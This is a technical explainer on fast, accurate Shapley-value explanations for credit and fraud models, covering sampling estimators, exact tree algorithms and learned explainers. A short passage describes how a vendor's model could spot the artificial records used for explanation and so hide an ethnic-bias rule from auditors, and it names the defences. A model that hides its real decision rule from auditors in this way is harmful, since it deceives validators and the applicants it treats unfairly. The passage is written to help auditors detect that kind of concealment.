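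Many programs already run the model on each sampled coalition together with its complement, because this tends to reduce the error. Fumagalli and colleagues proved why it works: with such pairs, the regression fits the odd and even parts separately. OddSHAP saves effort by not fitting the even part at all. It first fits gradient-boosted trees to the sampled values to find groups of variables that act jointly. It then fits a regression with a term for each single variable and for the most important groups *T* with an odd number of members:

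$$v_{\text{odd}}(S) \approx \sum_{|T|\ \text{odd}} \beta_T\,(-1)^{|S \cap T|}, \qquad \phi_i = -2\sum_{T \ni i} \frac{\beta_T}{|T|}$$

KernelSHAP has terms only for single variables, so with a limited sample, an effect that involves three variables at once distorts their scores. OddSHAP gives that effect its own term and divides it equally among the three. With 10,000 coalitions, its squared error was 6 to 62 times lower than that of LeverageSHAP, an improved version of KernelSHAP. With fewer than ten coalitions per variable, the sample is too small for this method, and OddSHAP uses the scores from the trees instead.

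In *ShapleyOG*, Rundel, Witter and colleagues (2026) went further by choosing the coalitions one pair at a time. Their method fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the value of every untried coalition and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. It then tries the pair that should most reduce the uncertainty about the Shapley values. The table shows errors on three of their datasets after 2,048 coalitions. Each figure is the squared error divided by the squared size of the true scores.

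| Dataset (variables) | KernelSHAP | LeverageSHAP | OddSHAP | ShapleyOG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer credit (20) | 0.0015 | 0.00030 | 0.00016 | 0.00012 |
| Bankruptcy (64) | 0.043 | 0.0012 | 0.00062 | 0.00019 |
| Heart-attack complications (111) | 0.024 | 0.0017 | 0.00082 | 0.00013 |

Taking the square root of the squared errors gives a typical error on the bankruptcy data of about 21% of the size of the scores for KernelSHAP, compared with 1.4% for ShapleyOG. The comparison is somewhat unfair to KernelSHAP because it ran without paired coalitions. LeverageSHAP used pairs, and on this dataset it was more accurate with 512 coalitions than KernelSHAP was with 8,192. A firm still using unpaired KernelSHAP could therefore cut its model runs by more than 90% by switching to a better estimator. The benefit is smaller with few variables. On the consumer-credit data, OddSHAP was more accurate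 than ShapleyOG at some sample sizes.

ShapleyOG also takes over a minute to choose 2,048 coalitions on the two larger datasets. Rundel and colleagues found that this extra time is worthwhile once evaluating a coalition takes about a tenth of a second, but that OddSHAP reaches the same accuracy sooner when it takes a hundredth. Even a model that needs only a millisecond per record takes a tenth of a second per coalition if each coalition uses 100 background records. At that speed, evaluating 2,048 coalitions takes nearly three and a half minutes, in addition to the time spent choosing them. That is acceptable for a validator studying a few cases, but too slow for an analyst with a customer on the phone.

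These errors are all measured against exact scores for a given way of filling in absent inputs. None of the estimators removes the variation caused by the choice of background records.

### Unrealistic records and hidden bias

Filling in absent inputs from random records can produce people who could not exist. If the method keeps an applicant's age of 19 and takes the length of employment from a random record, the model may score a teenager with 30 years in the same job. Lundberg and Lee treated variables as independent to simplify the calculation, but variables in real data rarely are. Many of the predictions behind a contribution score are therefore for records unlike any in the model's training data, and the model's output for those records may be meaningless.

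A dishonest supplier could exploit this. Zhou and colleagues cite research showing that explanation methods can be used to rationalise an unfair model's decisions. A model could apply a biased rule to realistic records and a harmless one to records that look artificial. KernelSHAP runs the model almost entirely on artificial records, so its scores would mostly reflect the harmless rule.

A model could hide bias from Shapley values by behaving differently on the artificial records used to calculate them. Suppose a model has 20 variables and a biased rule based on ethnic group, which adds 0.20 more to this applicant's risk than to the average applicant's. If the model detected every artificial record and applied the rule only to real ones, only the full and empty coalitions would reveal the bias, because only they use complete real records. The Shapley formula would then divide the 0.20 equally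 among all 20 variables. Ethnic group would score 0.01 instead of 0.20, and the other 19 variables would share the remaining 0.19, even though the biased rule doesn't use them. More samples would not help, because these are the exact Shapley values.

This is a serious weakness for a lender that can only probe a vendor's model from outside. A validator is more likely to find such a bias by comparing the model's predictions for real applicants who belong to different groups but are otherwise similar.

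Another defence, conditional sampling, draws absent inputs only from similar applicants. The 19-year-old then gets an employment history from other young applicants, which makes the filled-in records much harder for a model to distinguish from real ones. But this method can give a sizeable score to a variable that the model ignores, so a high score for ethnic group would not prove that the model uses it.

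Conditional sampling also takes a lot of work, because every coalition needs its own set of matching records. If one record in five matches the applicant on any given variable, and the matches are independent, about one in ten million matches on ten variables. A lender with a million past applicants would probably find none. It could accept looser matches, as Oliveira e Silva and colleagues did by giving more weight to similar records, or train a generative model to produce realistic values. They excluded methods that need a generative model from their comparison, because these are often too slow for systems that must explain many decisions quickly.

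## Exact contributions for tree models on millions of records

A lender that has its own tree ensemble can use the splits to compute exact Shapley values for millions of records in minutes, without sampling coalitions. These values still depend on how the method treats absent inputs, and common software for trees takes a shortcut there that can change which reason ranks first.

### Why trees escape the exponential cost

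A decision tree's prediction is the value at the leaf that a record reaches, and only the variables on the path to that leaf determine whether the record gets there. In a tree six splits deep, a path involves at most six variables, which form at most 64 coalitions. This limit holds however many columns the table has. One card-fraud dataset has 397 columns, which could form a 120-digit number of coalitions.

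Shapley values add up, so an algorithm can work on each leaf separately. The score of variable *i* is its total over every leaf *ℓ* of every tree *t*:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{t}\sum_{\ell \in t}\phi_i(\ell)$$

A variable that is not on the path to a leaf gets zero from that leaf, except under conditional sampling, as *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) points out. The fast algorithms for trees therefore don't solve the problem of finding similar applicants.

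### Two ways to treat an absent variable

Path-dependent SHAP follows both branches of any split on an absent variable and weights each branch by the share of training records that took it. The tree already stores those counts, so the method needs no background data. Background SHAP fills in the absent variables from background records and averages the results, as KernelSHAP does.

Suppose two trees each give 10 risk points to applicants with both low income and high debt, and none to anyone else. Tree A splits on income first and tree B on debt first. Of 100 applicants in the training data, 40 have both problems, 40 have neither, 10 have only low income and 10 have only high debt. The table shows explanations of the 10 points given to an applicant with both problems.

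| | Tree A, path-dependent | Tree B, path-dependent | Either tree, background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected points, nothing known | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Only income known | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Only debt known | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Both known | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **Income's score** | 4.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| **Debt's score** | 1.5 | 4.5 | 3 |

When only income is known, the path-dependent method reaches tree A's debt split and uses the counts there. Only low-income applicants reached that split in training, and 80% of them have high debt, so the expected score is 8. Tree B splits on debt first, so the counts at that split cover all applicants. Half of them have high debt, which gives an expected score of 5. In effect, the method fills in a variable from similar applicants at some splits and from all applicants at others, depending on the tree's layout.

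This is a serious defect for a lender that must state its principal reasons accurately, because the main reason for refusing this applicant would be income or debt depending on which variable the training program happened to split on first. Filom and colleagues, who worked at the American card issuer Discover, constructed a similar pair of trees and connected the problem to refusal notices. Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2024) proved in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* that the discrepancy can persist even with unlimited data.

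Liu and colleagues also measured the path-dependent method's error on 96 public datasets. They compared the average size of the leading effects, including joint effects of several variables, with the size calculated from the full background data. The path-dependent method was off by more than 30% for at least one leading effect in 33 datasets. Using only 100 background records instead reduced that number to 9. A small background sample is therefore usually more accurate than the path-dependent method, though not always accurate enough.

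XGBoost and LightGBM use path-dependent SHAP because it is fast. For years, background SHAP was too slow to run with more than a small sample.

### Eight years of computing in 16 seconds

Lundberg and colleagues published TreeSHAP in 2020, with a version for each way of treating absent variables. The algorithm keeps a running count of the coalitions that lead to each node instead of listing them. Sarpong and Commey say the path-dependent version's running time is proportional to *TLD*² for *T* trees with *L* leaves each and depth *D*. With 100 trees, 64 leaves and a depth of 6, that is about 230,000 elementary steps per record.

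The background version repeats its work for every pair of a case and a background record. In a test by Liu and colleagues, explaining 1,000 cases against 1,000 background records took 4.9 seconds, while explaining 8,000 against 8,000 took 295 seconds, about 60 times as long. The standard software, the shap package, limits this work by using at most 100 background records. If a user supplies more, it takes the first 100 without warning, which in a file sorted by date would be the oldest.

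Later algorithms sped up different parts of the computation. GPUTreeShap (2022) used graphics processors (GPUs) to handle many root-to-leaf paths at once, but still paired every case with every background record. Linear TreeSHAP (2022) removed one factor of *D* from the path-dependent running time by turning each path into a polynomial. PLTreeSHAP (2023) preprocessed the background data, so that running time grew with the number of cases plus the number of background records instead of their product.

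In *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (AAAI-26), Nadel and Wettenstein (2025) introduced a faster algorithm called WOODELF. They tested it on two datasets, using an XGBoost model with 100 trees of depth 6 for each. KDD Cup 1999 contains records of network intrusions, with about 3 million to explain and 4.9 million in the background. IEEE-CIS contains card-fraud data, with 472,432 transactions to explain and 118,108 in the background.

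| Background SHAP | Network intrusion | Card fraud |
|---|---|---|
| shap package | 8 years (estimate) | 10 days (estimate) |
| GPUTreeShap | 3 months (estimate) | 14 hours (estimate) |
| PLTreeSHAP | 44 minutes | 245 seconds |
| WOODELF, ordinary processor | 162 seconds | 12 seconds |
| WOODELF, GPU | 16 seconds | 10 seconds |

On the fraud data, WOODELF explained about 39,000 transactions a second on an ordinary processor. In the earlier cost example, a payment firm would have needed 9,600 graphics processors to explain 1,000 transactions a second with KernelSHAP. The comparison is loose because the models and data differ, but the gap is too wide for those differences to matter.

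The speed also improves the explanations. In the credit experiment described earlier, the choice of 100 background records alone changed the reasons for a refusal. When the method is fast enough, a lender can use all its records instead of choosing a sample, and every rerun gives the same scores.

### How WOODELF works

Nadel and Wettenstein illustrate the method with a medical decision tree. One path leads to a leaf with a value of 4 if a patient is under 55, has blood sugar of at least 75 and has cholesterol under 210. The patient in the example is 35, with blood sugar of 60 and cholesterol of 200. The background record is a 60-year-old with blood sugar of 80 and cholesterol of 180.

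The algorithm first builds a decision pattern for each record, with a 1 for each split where the record would stay on the path and a 0 for each split where it would leave.

| Split on the path | Patient | Background record | Condition for reaching the leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age under 55 | 1 | 0 | Age known |
| Sugar at least 75 | 0 | 1 | Sugar absent |
| Cholesterol under 210 | 1 | 1 | None |

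The patient's pattern is 101 and the background record's is 011. Comparing them split by split gives the conditions in the last column. If only the patient stays on the path at a split, the variable must be known so that the tree uses the patient's value. If only the background record stays, the variable must be absent. If both stay, the split imposes no condition. If both leave, no coalition can reach the leaf.

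The result is a weighted cube, meaning a set of conditions that must all hold together with the value they earn. In this case the leaf contributes 4 if age is known and sugar is absent, and nothing otherwise. If *p* variables must be known, *a* variables must be absent and the leaf is worth *w*, the Shapley values are

$$\phi_i = \begin{cases} \;\;\,w\,\dfrac{(p-1)!\,a!}{(p+a)!} & \text{if } i \text{ must be known}\\[2ex] -w\,\dfrac{p!\,(a-1)!}{(p+a)!} & \text{if } i \text{ must be absent}\end{cases}$$

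and zero for every other variable. The fractions come from counting orders. A variable that must be known earns the leaf's value only if it joins last among the variables that must be known, and before any that must be absent. A variable that must be absent loses that value only if it is the first of its kind to join, after all those that must be known.

With *p* = *a* = 1 and *w* = 4, age gets 4 × ½ = +2 and sugar gets −2. Adding age and then sugar takes the leaf's contribution from 0 to 4 and back to 0, so age gets +4 and sugar gets −4. Adding sugar first keeps the contribution at 0 throughout, so both get 0. Averaging over the two orders gives the same +2 and −2. These sum to zero because neither complete record reaches the leaf. The patient's sugar is too low, and the background person is too old.

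WOODELF avoids repeating this for every pair of records, which would take as much computation as before. A leaf six splits deep has at most 64 possible patterns, whether the background holds 500 records or five million, so WOODELF counts how many background records have each pattern, applies the formula once to each pair of patterns, and weights the results by the counts. This produces a look-up table for each leaf that lists the leaf's contributions for each pattern a patient can have. To explain a patient's prediction, the algorithm finds the patient's pattern at each leaf, looks up the contributions and adds them.

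An institution could keep such tables for as long as the model stays in use. Filom and colleagues proposed this for CatBoost, a boosting program that uses the same split across each level of a tree. Once the tables exist, explaining a record takes a number of steps proportional to the number of trees times their depth, much like making the prediction. The tables should also make it quick to explain a single new transaction, though a batch time such as 12 seconds doesn't show how long that would take.

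WOODELF can also calculate interaction values, which recover some of the information lost in ordinary Shapley values. The interaction value of two variables is the difference between one variable's score when the other is always known and its score when the other is always absent. In the first loan example, debt adds 0.30 when income is known and 0.20 when it is absent, so the interaction value is 0.10. It is zero for the alternative model, which has identical Shapley values but no joint effect. On the fraud data, WOODELF computed the interaction values of all 78,606 pairs of the 397 variables for all 472,432 transactions in 19 seconds on an ordinary processor. Because there are so many pairs, these values are more useful to a validator than to a customer.

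### Deep trees

The number of pattern pairs that can reach a leaf triples with each extra split, from 729 at depth 6 to more than 14 million at depth 15. As this number grows, both WOODELF and PLTreeSHAP slow down and eventually run out of memory. This affects ordinary models because LightGBM sets no depth limit by default. *WOODELF-HD* (Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker, 2026) also cites a study of 38 datasets in which the best maximum depth for XGBoost was around 13.

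WOODELF-HD reduces the tripling to roughly a doubling. It arranges the pattern pairs in a square table and divides the table into quarters according to one split. The quarter in which both records leave the path is all zeros. The quarter in which both stay is the sum of the other two, because the record then reaches the leaf both with the variable known and with it absent. Only the other two quarters therefore need calculation, and the same saving applies again within each of them. WOODELF-HD also handles one leaf at a time to save memory.

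The team tested it on the fraud data with the roles reversed, explaining 118,108 transactions against a background of 472,432. They used a LightGBM ensemble of 100 trees and a machine with 50 GB of memory.

| Depth | PLTreeSHAP | WOODELF | WOODELF-HD | WOODELF-HD, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 186 seconds | 12 seconds | 14 seconds | 18 seconds |
| 12 | 3.8 hours | 58 minutes | 104 seconds | 99 seconds |
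| 15 | 12.8 hours (estimate) | 36 hours (estimate) | 285 seconds | 171 seconds |
| 18 | Out of memory | Out of memory | 24 minutes | 4.6 minutes |
| 21 | Out of memory | Out of memory | 3 hours | 12 minutes |

Even at depth 21, three hours works out to about a tenth of a second per transaction. Nobody knows whether an algorithm for background SHAP can avoid exponential growth with depth altogether. For a lender, limiting tree depth during training is the easier solution, provided the model loses little accuracy.

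### Rounding errors, and how quadrature avoids them

Several path-dependent algorithms handle deep trees quickly but get the scores wrong because of rounding error, which grows when a calculation subtracts large numbers that are nearly equal. In single precision, which keeps about seven digits, 1,000,000.1 minus 1,000,000 comes out as 0.125 instead of 0.1.

Linear TreeSHAP is especially vulnerable to numerical error because it recovers the coefficients of a polynomial from its values at a few points. *TreeGrad-Ranker* (Li, Yu and Low, 2026) found that at depth 20 this step can magnify small errors more than 100,000 times. The original TreeSHAP has a milder version of the problem. *Improved Feature Importance Computations for Tree Models* (2021) found that errors swamped the scores on an artificial tree about 50 splits deep. More worryingly for practical use, different implementations ranked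 the top ten variables differently in a model of data from NHANES, an American health survey.

The solution is to replace the polynomial's coefficients with an average. Suppose every variable other than *i* is known with probability *p*, independently of the rest. The expected change when *i* joins, averaged over all values of *p* from 0 to 1, is the Shapley value. For one leaf in the path-dependent method, this gives

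$$\phi_i = R\,(q_i - 1)\int_0^1 \prod_{j \neq i}\bigl(1 - p + p\,q_j\bigr)\,dp$$

*R* is the leaf's expected contribution when no variables are known, and the product covers the other variables on the path. Knowing variable *j* multiplies that contribution by *q<sub>j</sub>*, which is zero if the applicant's value leads away from the leaf.

In tree A, the leaf worth 10 points has *R* = 10 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 4. Knowing that the applicant has low income doubles the contribution, because half of all applicants have low income. Knowing that the applicant has high debt multiplies it by 1.25. The average of 1 + 0.25*p* is 1.125, so income's score is 4 × (2 − 1) × 1.125 = 4.5, as in the table.

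Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a numerical integration method, computes such an average from the polynomial's values at a few fixed points. With *n* points it is exact for polynomials up to degree 2*n* − 1, so a path with ten different variables needs only five points. All the factors in the product are positive at those points, so multiplying them causes no cancellation.

Li and colleagues introduced this approach to trees in February 2026 with the TreeGrad-Shap algorithm. Its errors were up to 10<sup>15</sup> times smaller than those of Linear TreeSHAP. In May, *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) showed that eight points are enough in practice for single precision at every depth tested, including in a model on which TreeSHAP became unstable beyond depth 32. A fixed number of points also suits processors that do the same arithmetic on several numbers at once. On 12 XGBoost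 models, Quadrature-TreeSHAP was 1.06 to 10.6 times as fast as TreeSHAP on an ordinary processor. For a model of census incomes with 1,000 trees of depth up to 16, it took 1.3 seconds to explain the predictions for 1,000 people, compared with 7.8 seconds for TreeSHAP.

Many institutions will get this improvement through a software update, since XGBoost (2026) announced that version 3.3.0 of its library uses the new algorithm. The update calculates the scores more accurately, but they remain path-dependent, so income still gets 4.5 in tree A and 1.5 in tree B even though both trees represent the same model.

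*QuadraSHAP* (Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues, 2026), another quadrature method, also works for background SHAP and for some models other than trees. It applies to any model that is a weighted sum of products with one factor per variable, including the Cox model, which medical researchers use to study survival times. The user sets the largest acceptable error, and the method calculates how many quadrature points it needs. On a survival problem with 396,065 input variables, an exact explanation took about five minutes on a GPU. Allowing an error of one in a million reduced that to 0.36 seconds.

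### When the trees are only part of the model

All these algorithms rely on the model adding up the outputs of its trees. In a boosted classifier, as in logistic regression, the sum is the log-odds, so the fast scores are exact on that scale but not for the probability. The reasons can rank differently on the two scales, so a bank should record which one its explanations use.

If a lender averages the outputs of a tree ensemble and a neural network, it can average their Shapley values too. But it usually has to estimate the network's values by sampling, so the result is no more reliable than that estimate. A stacked credit model, which feeds the outputs of the trees and other models into a final model, is harder to explain. If the final model combines those outputs nonlinearly, the component models' Shapley values can't be added to get the stacked model's, and there is generally no fast exact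 method.

One workaround is to train a tree ensemble to imitate the whole system and then explain the ensemble's predictions. Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu cite several recent uses of this approach. It is fast, but the scores are exact only for the ensemble. If the ensemble's prediction for an applicant differs from the real system's, the explanation describes a decision that the lender did not make. Even when the predictions match, the reasons for them may differ.

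Uncertainty is also harder to calculate for an ensemble than for a single tree. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) measures how far a score could move if a few extra training records landed in a tree's leaves. A lender could use this range to check whether the fourth reason on a refusal notice reliably ranks above the fifth. The exact solution works for one tree. Merging an ensemble into a single equivalent tree would extend the solution to ensembles, but that tree could be enormous, and computing exact ranges for large ensembles remains an open problem.

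## Explainers trained to answer in one pass

A neural network has no splits for an exact algorithm to follow. A bank that needs fast explanations of one can instead train a second network, called a learned explainer, to predict the contribution scores directly from a case's data. Training may take hours, but each explanation then needs only a forward pass, a single run of the explainer from input to output.

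### Training without correct scores

The obvious way to train an explainer is to show it thousands of cases with their correct Shapley values, but computing those values is exactly the expense the bank wants to avoid. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, found a way to do without them. KernelSHAP fits a separate weighted regression for each case. FastSHAP trains one network to minimise the same kind of error across all cases at once:

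$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\Bigl[\bigl(v_x(S)-v_x(\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i(x;\theta)\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Here *x* is a case, *θ* stands for the network's adjustable weights and *φ<sub>i</sub>*(*x*; *θ*) is the score it predicts for variable *i*. At each step, the program draws past cases, draws coalitions in proportion to KernelSHAP's weights, and adjusts *θ* to reduce the error. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the best possible *θ* gives exact Shapley values, provided the scores add up to the prediction minus the average prediction.

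FastSHAP can enforce that condition by spreading any shortfall equally over the *d* variables:

$$\phi_i^{\text{corrected}}=\phi_i+\frac{1}{d}\Bigl(v_x(F)-v_x(\varnothing)-\sum_{j}\phi_j\Bigr)$$

In the earlier loan example, the scores had to total 0.40, and the correct ones were 0.15 for income and 0.25 for debt. If the network predicts 0.12 and 0.24, the total is 0.04 short, so the correction adds 0.02 to each score, giving 0.14 and 0.26. Jethani and colleagues proved that this correction never moves the scores as a whole further from the true values. But it makes the total useless as a check, because an explainer that wrongly gave income 0.25 and debt 0.15 would also reach 0.40.

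Training also needs a value for every coalition drawn. By default, FastSHAP gets it from a surrogate, another network trained to reproduce the model's predictions when some inputs are blank. One run of the surrogate replaces an average over many background records. In effect, this is conditional sampling without the search for matching records, so it can also give credit to variables that the model ignores. A lender that wants to avoid this can train FastSHAP with ordinary background records. On bank-marketing data, the explainer kept its speed advantage with both methods.

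On three other datasets, KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 model runs per case to match the accuracy of one FastSHAP pass. The most efficient sampling method needed 200 to 500. FastSHAP is therefore hundreds of times faster, but only about as accurate as a modest sample. A validator who can run the model 10,000 times for a case will usually get a more accurate explanation by sampling.

### Learning from noisy estimates

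In *Stochastic Amortization*, Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained explainers by ordinary regression on quick, inaccurate estimates of the Shapley values. Amortization here means spreading the computation used for training over many explanations. Suppose 100 nearly identical applicants all have a true debt score of 0.25, and a short sampling run estimates each one with a typical error of 0.10. A network trained to minimise squared error will predict roughly the average of the 100 estimates, whose typical error is only 0.01.

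This works if the estimates are unbiased, meaning that their errors average out to zero. Writing *φ̃*(*x*) for the noisy estimate and *φ*(*x*) for the true scores,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\phi(x;\theta)-\tilde\phi(x)\|^2=\mathbb{E}\,\|\phi(x;\theta)-\phi(x)\|^2+N$$

Training minimises the left side. *N* is the variance of the noise, which does not depend on the network, so training also minimises the error against the true scores. Noise only slows training, but the network learns any bias in the estimates. If they are 0.05 too high on average, the network learns to be 0.05 too high. When Covert and colleagues tried an estimator with a known bias, the explainer performed poorly.

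The same reasoning applies to background data. If a lender computes every estimate from the same 100 records, the explainer learns the error caused by that particular selection. Drawing new records for each estimate turns that error into noise, which training averages out.

Covert and colleagues tested the method on photographs divided into 196 patches. The explainer's error was similar to that of KernelSHAP with 10,000 to 40,000 samples per image, although the training estimates used about a tenth as many. They also compared the two approaches using equal computation. KernelSHAP alone used 2,440 samples per image, while the explainer used 2,257 for its training estimates and the rest of the computation for training. The explainer was more accurate for collections of 250 to 10,000 images. It was about as accurate as FastSHAP when both used the same amount of computation. Nobody can tell in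 advance how much sampling the training estimates need to reach a given accuracy.

The method can also estimate how much each training record contributes to a model's accuracy. This version, Data Shapley, applies the Shapley formula to training records instead of input variables, and scores each subset of records by the accuracy of a model trained only on that subset. Scoring each subset requires training a model, so earlier studies typically stopped at fewer than 1,000 records. Covert and colleagues made a few rough estimates for each record and trained a network on them. For 50,000 images with five samples each, the correlation with the reference values was 0.58 for the raw estimates and 0.81 for the network's predictions. The network was nearly as accurate on images outside its training set, so an institution could value part of an archive by sampling and use the network to value the rest.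 The predictions also identified mislabelled examples more reliably than the raw estimates did, which would help a hospital with too few radiologists to recheck every old scan. Covert and colleagues left datasets with millions of records to future work.

### Scores built into a foundation model

Sena and Azevedo (2026), in *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models*, removed the separate explainer altogether. A tabular foundation model learns from huge numbers of artificial tables how to predict a missing column. To use one, a lender supplies a table of past applicants with known outcomes together with the new applicants, and the model predicts the new outcomes without further training. Sena and Azevedo's version, ShapPFN, computes a base value and a score for each input variable, then adds them up to get its prediction:

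$$f(x)=\text{base}+\sum_i \phi_i(x)$$

The sum is therefore correct by construction, but the terms are not necessarily Shapley values. A second penalty during training makes them so by comparing the sum for a coalition with the model's average output when random rows fill in the other variables. Adding this penalty raised the R² between the scores and KernelSHAP's from 0.18 to 0.96. The average cosine similarity with the penalty was 0.99, where 1 would mean that the two sets of scores were exactly proportional.

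ShapPFN took an average of 0.06 seconds to explain 50 cases, and KernelSHAP took 610 seconds. That is about a millisecond per case for ShapPFN and 12 seconds for KernelSHAP. A few slow datasets dominate KernelSHAP's average, and its median was 114 seconds. All 14 datasets had few input variables, because KernelSHAP was too slow on wider tables, so the result is weak evidence about a fraud model with hundreds of columns.

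A bank can get these explanations only if it uses ShapPFN to make its predictions. Across a larger set of benchmarks, ShapPFN's mean AUC was 0.848, compared with 0.872 for TabPFN v2, a leading model of the same type. The explanations do not seem to cause the lower score, since a similar small model without them also scored 0.848.

### What a good average can hide

An explainer can reach a cosine similarity of 0.99 and still put a wrong reason on a refusal notice. Suppose the true scores of an applicant's five main variables are 0.30, 0.20, 0.15, 0.11 and 0.10, and the explainer predicts 0.30, 0.20, 0.15, 0.09 and 0.12. The similarity is above 0.99, but a notice with four reasons would list the fifth variable instead of the fourth. ShapPFN's rank correlation with KernelSHAP, which measures agreement on the order of the variables, was lower than its cosine similarity, with an average of 0.95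 and a minimum of 0.85. In the fraud analysts' study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, even the best-matching learned explainer chose a different top variable from KernelSHAP about 10% of the time.

Averages also combine easy cases with hard ones. Paes, Wei and Calmon (2024), in *Selective Explanations*, measured the errors of learned explainers case by case. On census data, the mean squared error was 0.014 overall but below 0.003 for the half of cases that their method predicted to be most reliable, so the other half must have averaged at least 0.025, over eight times as much. The proportions were similar for a language model that detects toxic text. In one restaurant review that a model had classed as negative, the explainer missed "not amazing" and wrongly highlighted "Better than".

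Explanations of rare cases are likely to be among the least accurate. A learned explainer is accurate because it pools information from similar cases, and few cases resemble an applicant with an unusual history. Training also minimises the average error, to which rare cases contribute little. This matters for fraud detection, where fraudulent transactions are a few per cent of the total but make up much of what analysts review. A payment firm could include more fraudulent transactions in the explainer's training data.

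Paes and colleagues found two ways to predict which explanations will be poor: training 20 explainers from different random starts to see where they disagree, and training another network to predict the explainer's error. On the two language models they tested, the error predictor worked almost as well as knowing the true errors, so a service could use it to decide which inputs to send to a slower explanation method.

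### When a learned explainer pays for itself

A learned explainer saves computing time once the number of explanations exceeds

$$n^{*}=\frac{\text{training time}}{\text{time per case with the alternative}-\text{time per case with the explainer}}$$

The table applies this to FastSHAP, using image timings from Jethani and colleagues and credit timings from *LightningSHAP* (Napolitano and Cagliero, 2026). The credit timings are for a small neural network with 23 input variables.

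| Data | Alternative | Training | 1,000 cases, alternative | 1,000 cases, FastSHAP | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette photographs | KernelSHAP | 146 minutes | 1,090 minutes | 0.04 minutes | 134 cases |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | KernelSHAP | 694 minutes | 454 minutes | 0.04 minutes | 1,530 cases |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | GradCAM | 694 minutes | 0.38 minutes | 0.04 minutes | 2.0 million cases |
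| Credit | Unbiased KernelSHAP | 31 minutes | 5.8 seconds | 0.017 seconds | 319,000 cases |

Whether FastSHAP saves time depends heavily on the method it replaces. GradCAM, which uses an image network's gradients to highlight important regions, is so fast that FastSHAP has to explain two million images to make up the time spent training it. A hospital would need a reason other than speed to prefer FastSHAP, such as better explanations. On CIFAR-10, removing the regions FastSHAP marked as important reduced the model's accuracy more than removing those GradCAM marked, but on Imagenette there was almost no difference.

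On the credit data, a lender with a million refusals a month would pass the break-even point in about ten days. But it would save only about an hour, because KernelSHAP could explain all million refusals in 97 minutes on the test machine, compared with 31 minutes for FastSHAP including training. Permutation sampling, which adds the variables in random orders, was much more accurate than FastSHAP, with an error of 0.003 against 0.083, and took about 15 milliseconds per case. A lender with a small network can therefore get accurate explanations fast enough for an online application without training an explainer. Learned explainers are more useful for large models, where a single run takes a lot of computation.

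### Shifted data and retrained models

A learned explainer is only reliable on data like the data it was trained on. *Towards Faithful Neural Network Intrinsic Interpretation with Shapley Additive Self-Attribution* (2023) tested FastSHAP and a network that scores its own inputs on data with a large random shift added to every variable. It warns that learned scores may become less accurate under such a shift. Real data also shift, though less drastically. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, Ozechi (2026) compared the first 60% of a card-transaction dataset with four later periods. In each later period, between 54% and 70% of the 376 variables had significantly different distributions, although the relationship between the variables and fraud had not detectably changed.

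Retraining the model causes a different problem, because the old explainer still describes the old model. Ozechi measured the effect for an isolation forest, which flags transactions that random splits easily separate from the rest. He replaced the five variables that an explanation ranked highest with typical values and recorded how much the model's score changed. When the explanations came from the original model, a retrained model's score changed 23% to 28% less than when they came from the retrained model itself. The change was still about 14 times as large as when he replaced five random variables, and the gap between the old and new explanations did not widen over time.

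Ozechi's explanations came from the structure of the forest, not from a learned explainer, so the loss may be a different size for learned explainers. But the cause would be the same, because even a perfect copy of the old model's explanations is out of date. FastSHAP's correction would also hide the problem. If the new model predicts a risk of 0.70 where the old one predicted 0.60, the correction spreads the extra 0.10 equally over all the variables, and the total looks right. A lender that must state the factors it actually scored should train and test a new explainer with every new version of its model. ShapPFN avoids this problem because the same network produces both the prediction and the scores.

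### Cheaper retraining

Each new explainer must reach the break-even point before the next model update. To shorten training, Napolitano and Cagliero merged FastSHAP's surrogate and explainer into one network, LightningSHAP. The sum of its scores for a coalition also serves as its estimate of the model's prediction for that coalition. On the credit data, this cut training from 1,847 seconds to 720 and the break-even point from 319,000 cases to 124,000. The error fell from 0.083 to 0.033, still about ten times that of permutation sampling. On the two smallest datasets, LightningSHAP took longer to train than FastSHAP.

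They also simulated a week of network-intrusion detection, retraining both the model and its explainer every day. LightningSHAP needed up to 70% less total computing time than FastSHAP and had lower error on all seven days.

Another way to save time is to start from an existing explainer. *TVE* (2023) pre-trains one on the general-purpose part of an image model, before anyone adapts the model to a particular task. The explainer worked on adapted models without further training, and it was a good starting point for one more training pass through the new data. That would suit a hospital that adapts one foundation model to several kinds of scan. Using less training data can also save time. Yang (2026), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, found that an explainer for text classifiers learned efficiently from 10% of the training data. It was more faithful than KernelSHAP with 200 samples, but less faithful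 than sampling that used more compute.

In *OperatorSHAP*, Stiller, Czaja and colleagues (2026) train an explainer for models of physical processes such as airflow. Training it becomes worthwhile after 11,000 to 370,000 explanations, depending on the process and the alternative method. They write that few people outside industry will need that many before the model changes. They also found that integrated gradients, which adds up a model's gradients along a path from a baseline input to the actual one, was about as accurate on most of their problems and needs no training. However, it requires access to the gradients, and it gave every input a score of zero when the output was a yes-or-no decision, because such an output does not respond to tiny changes.

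A payment firm that explains 1,000 transactions a second would reach 370,000 explanations in about six minutes. A hospital that explains 200 scans a day would need 55 days to reach 11,000 and about five years to reach 370,000.

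## Explaining a language model's answer from its input and its stated reasoning

The explainers described so far work on inputs with a fixed layout, such as the columns of a table or the patches of an image, but a loan file has no fixed layout. Suppose a lender gives a language model a loan file of 4,000 tokens (words and pieces of words), and the model recommends refusal. The file has about 200 sentences in ten sections, including the application form, an employer's letter and the loan officer's notes. To look for the reasons, the lender can hide parts of the file and run the model again, or read the reasoning that the model writes out before its answer.

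### What it costs to score a text

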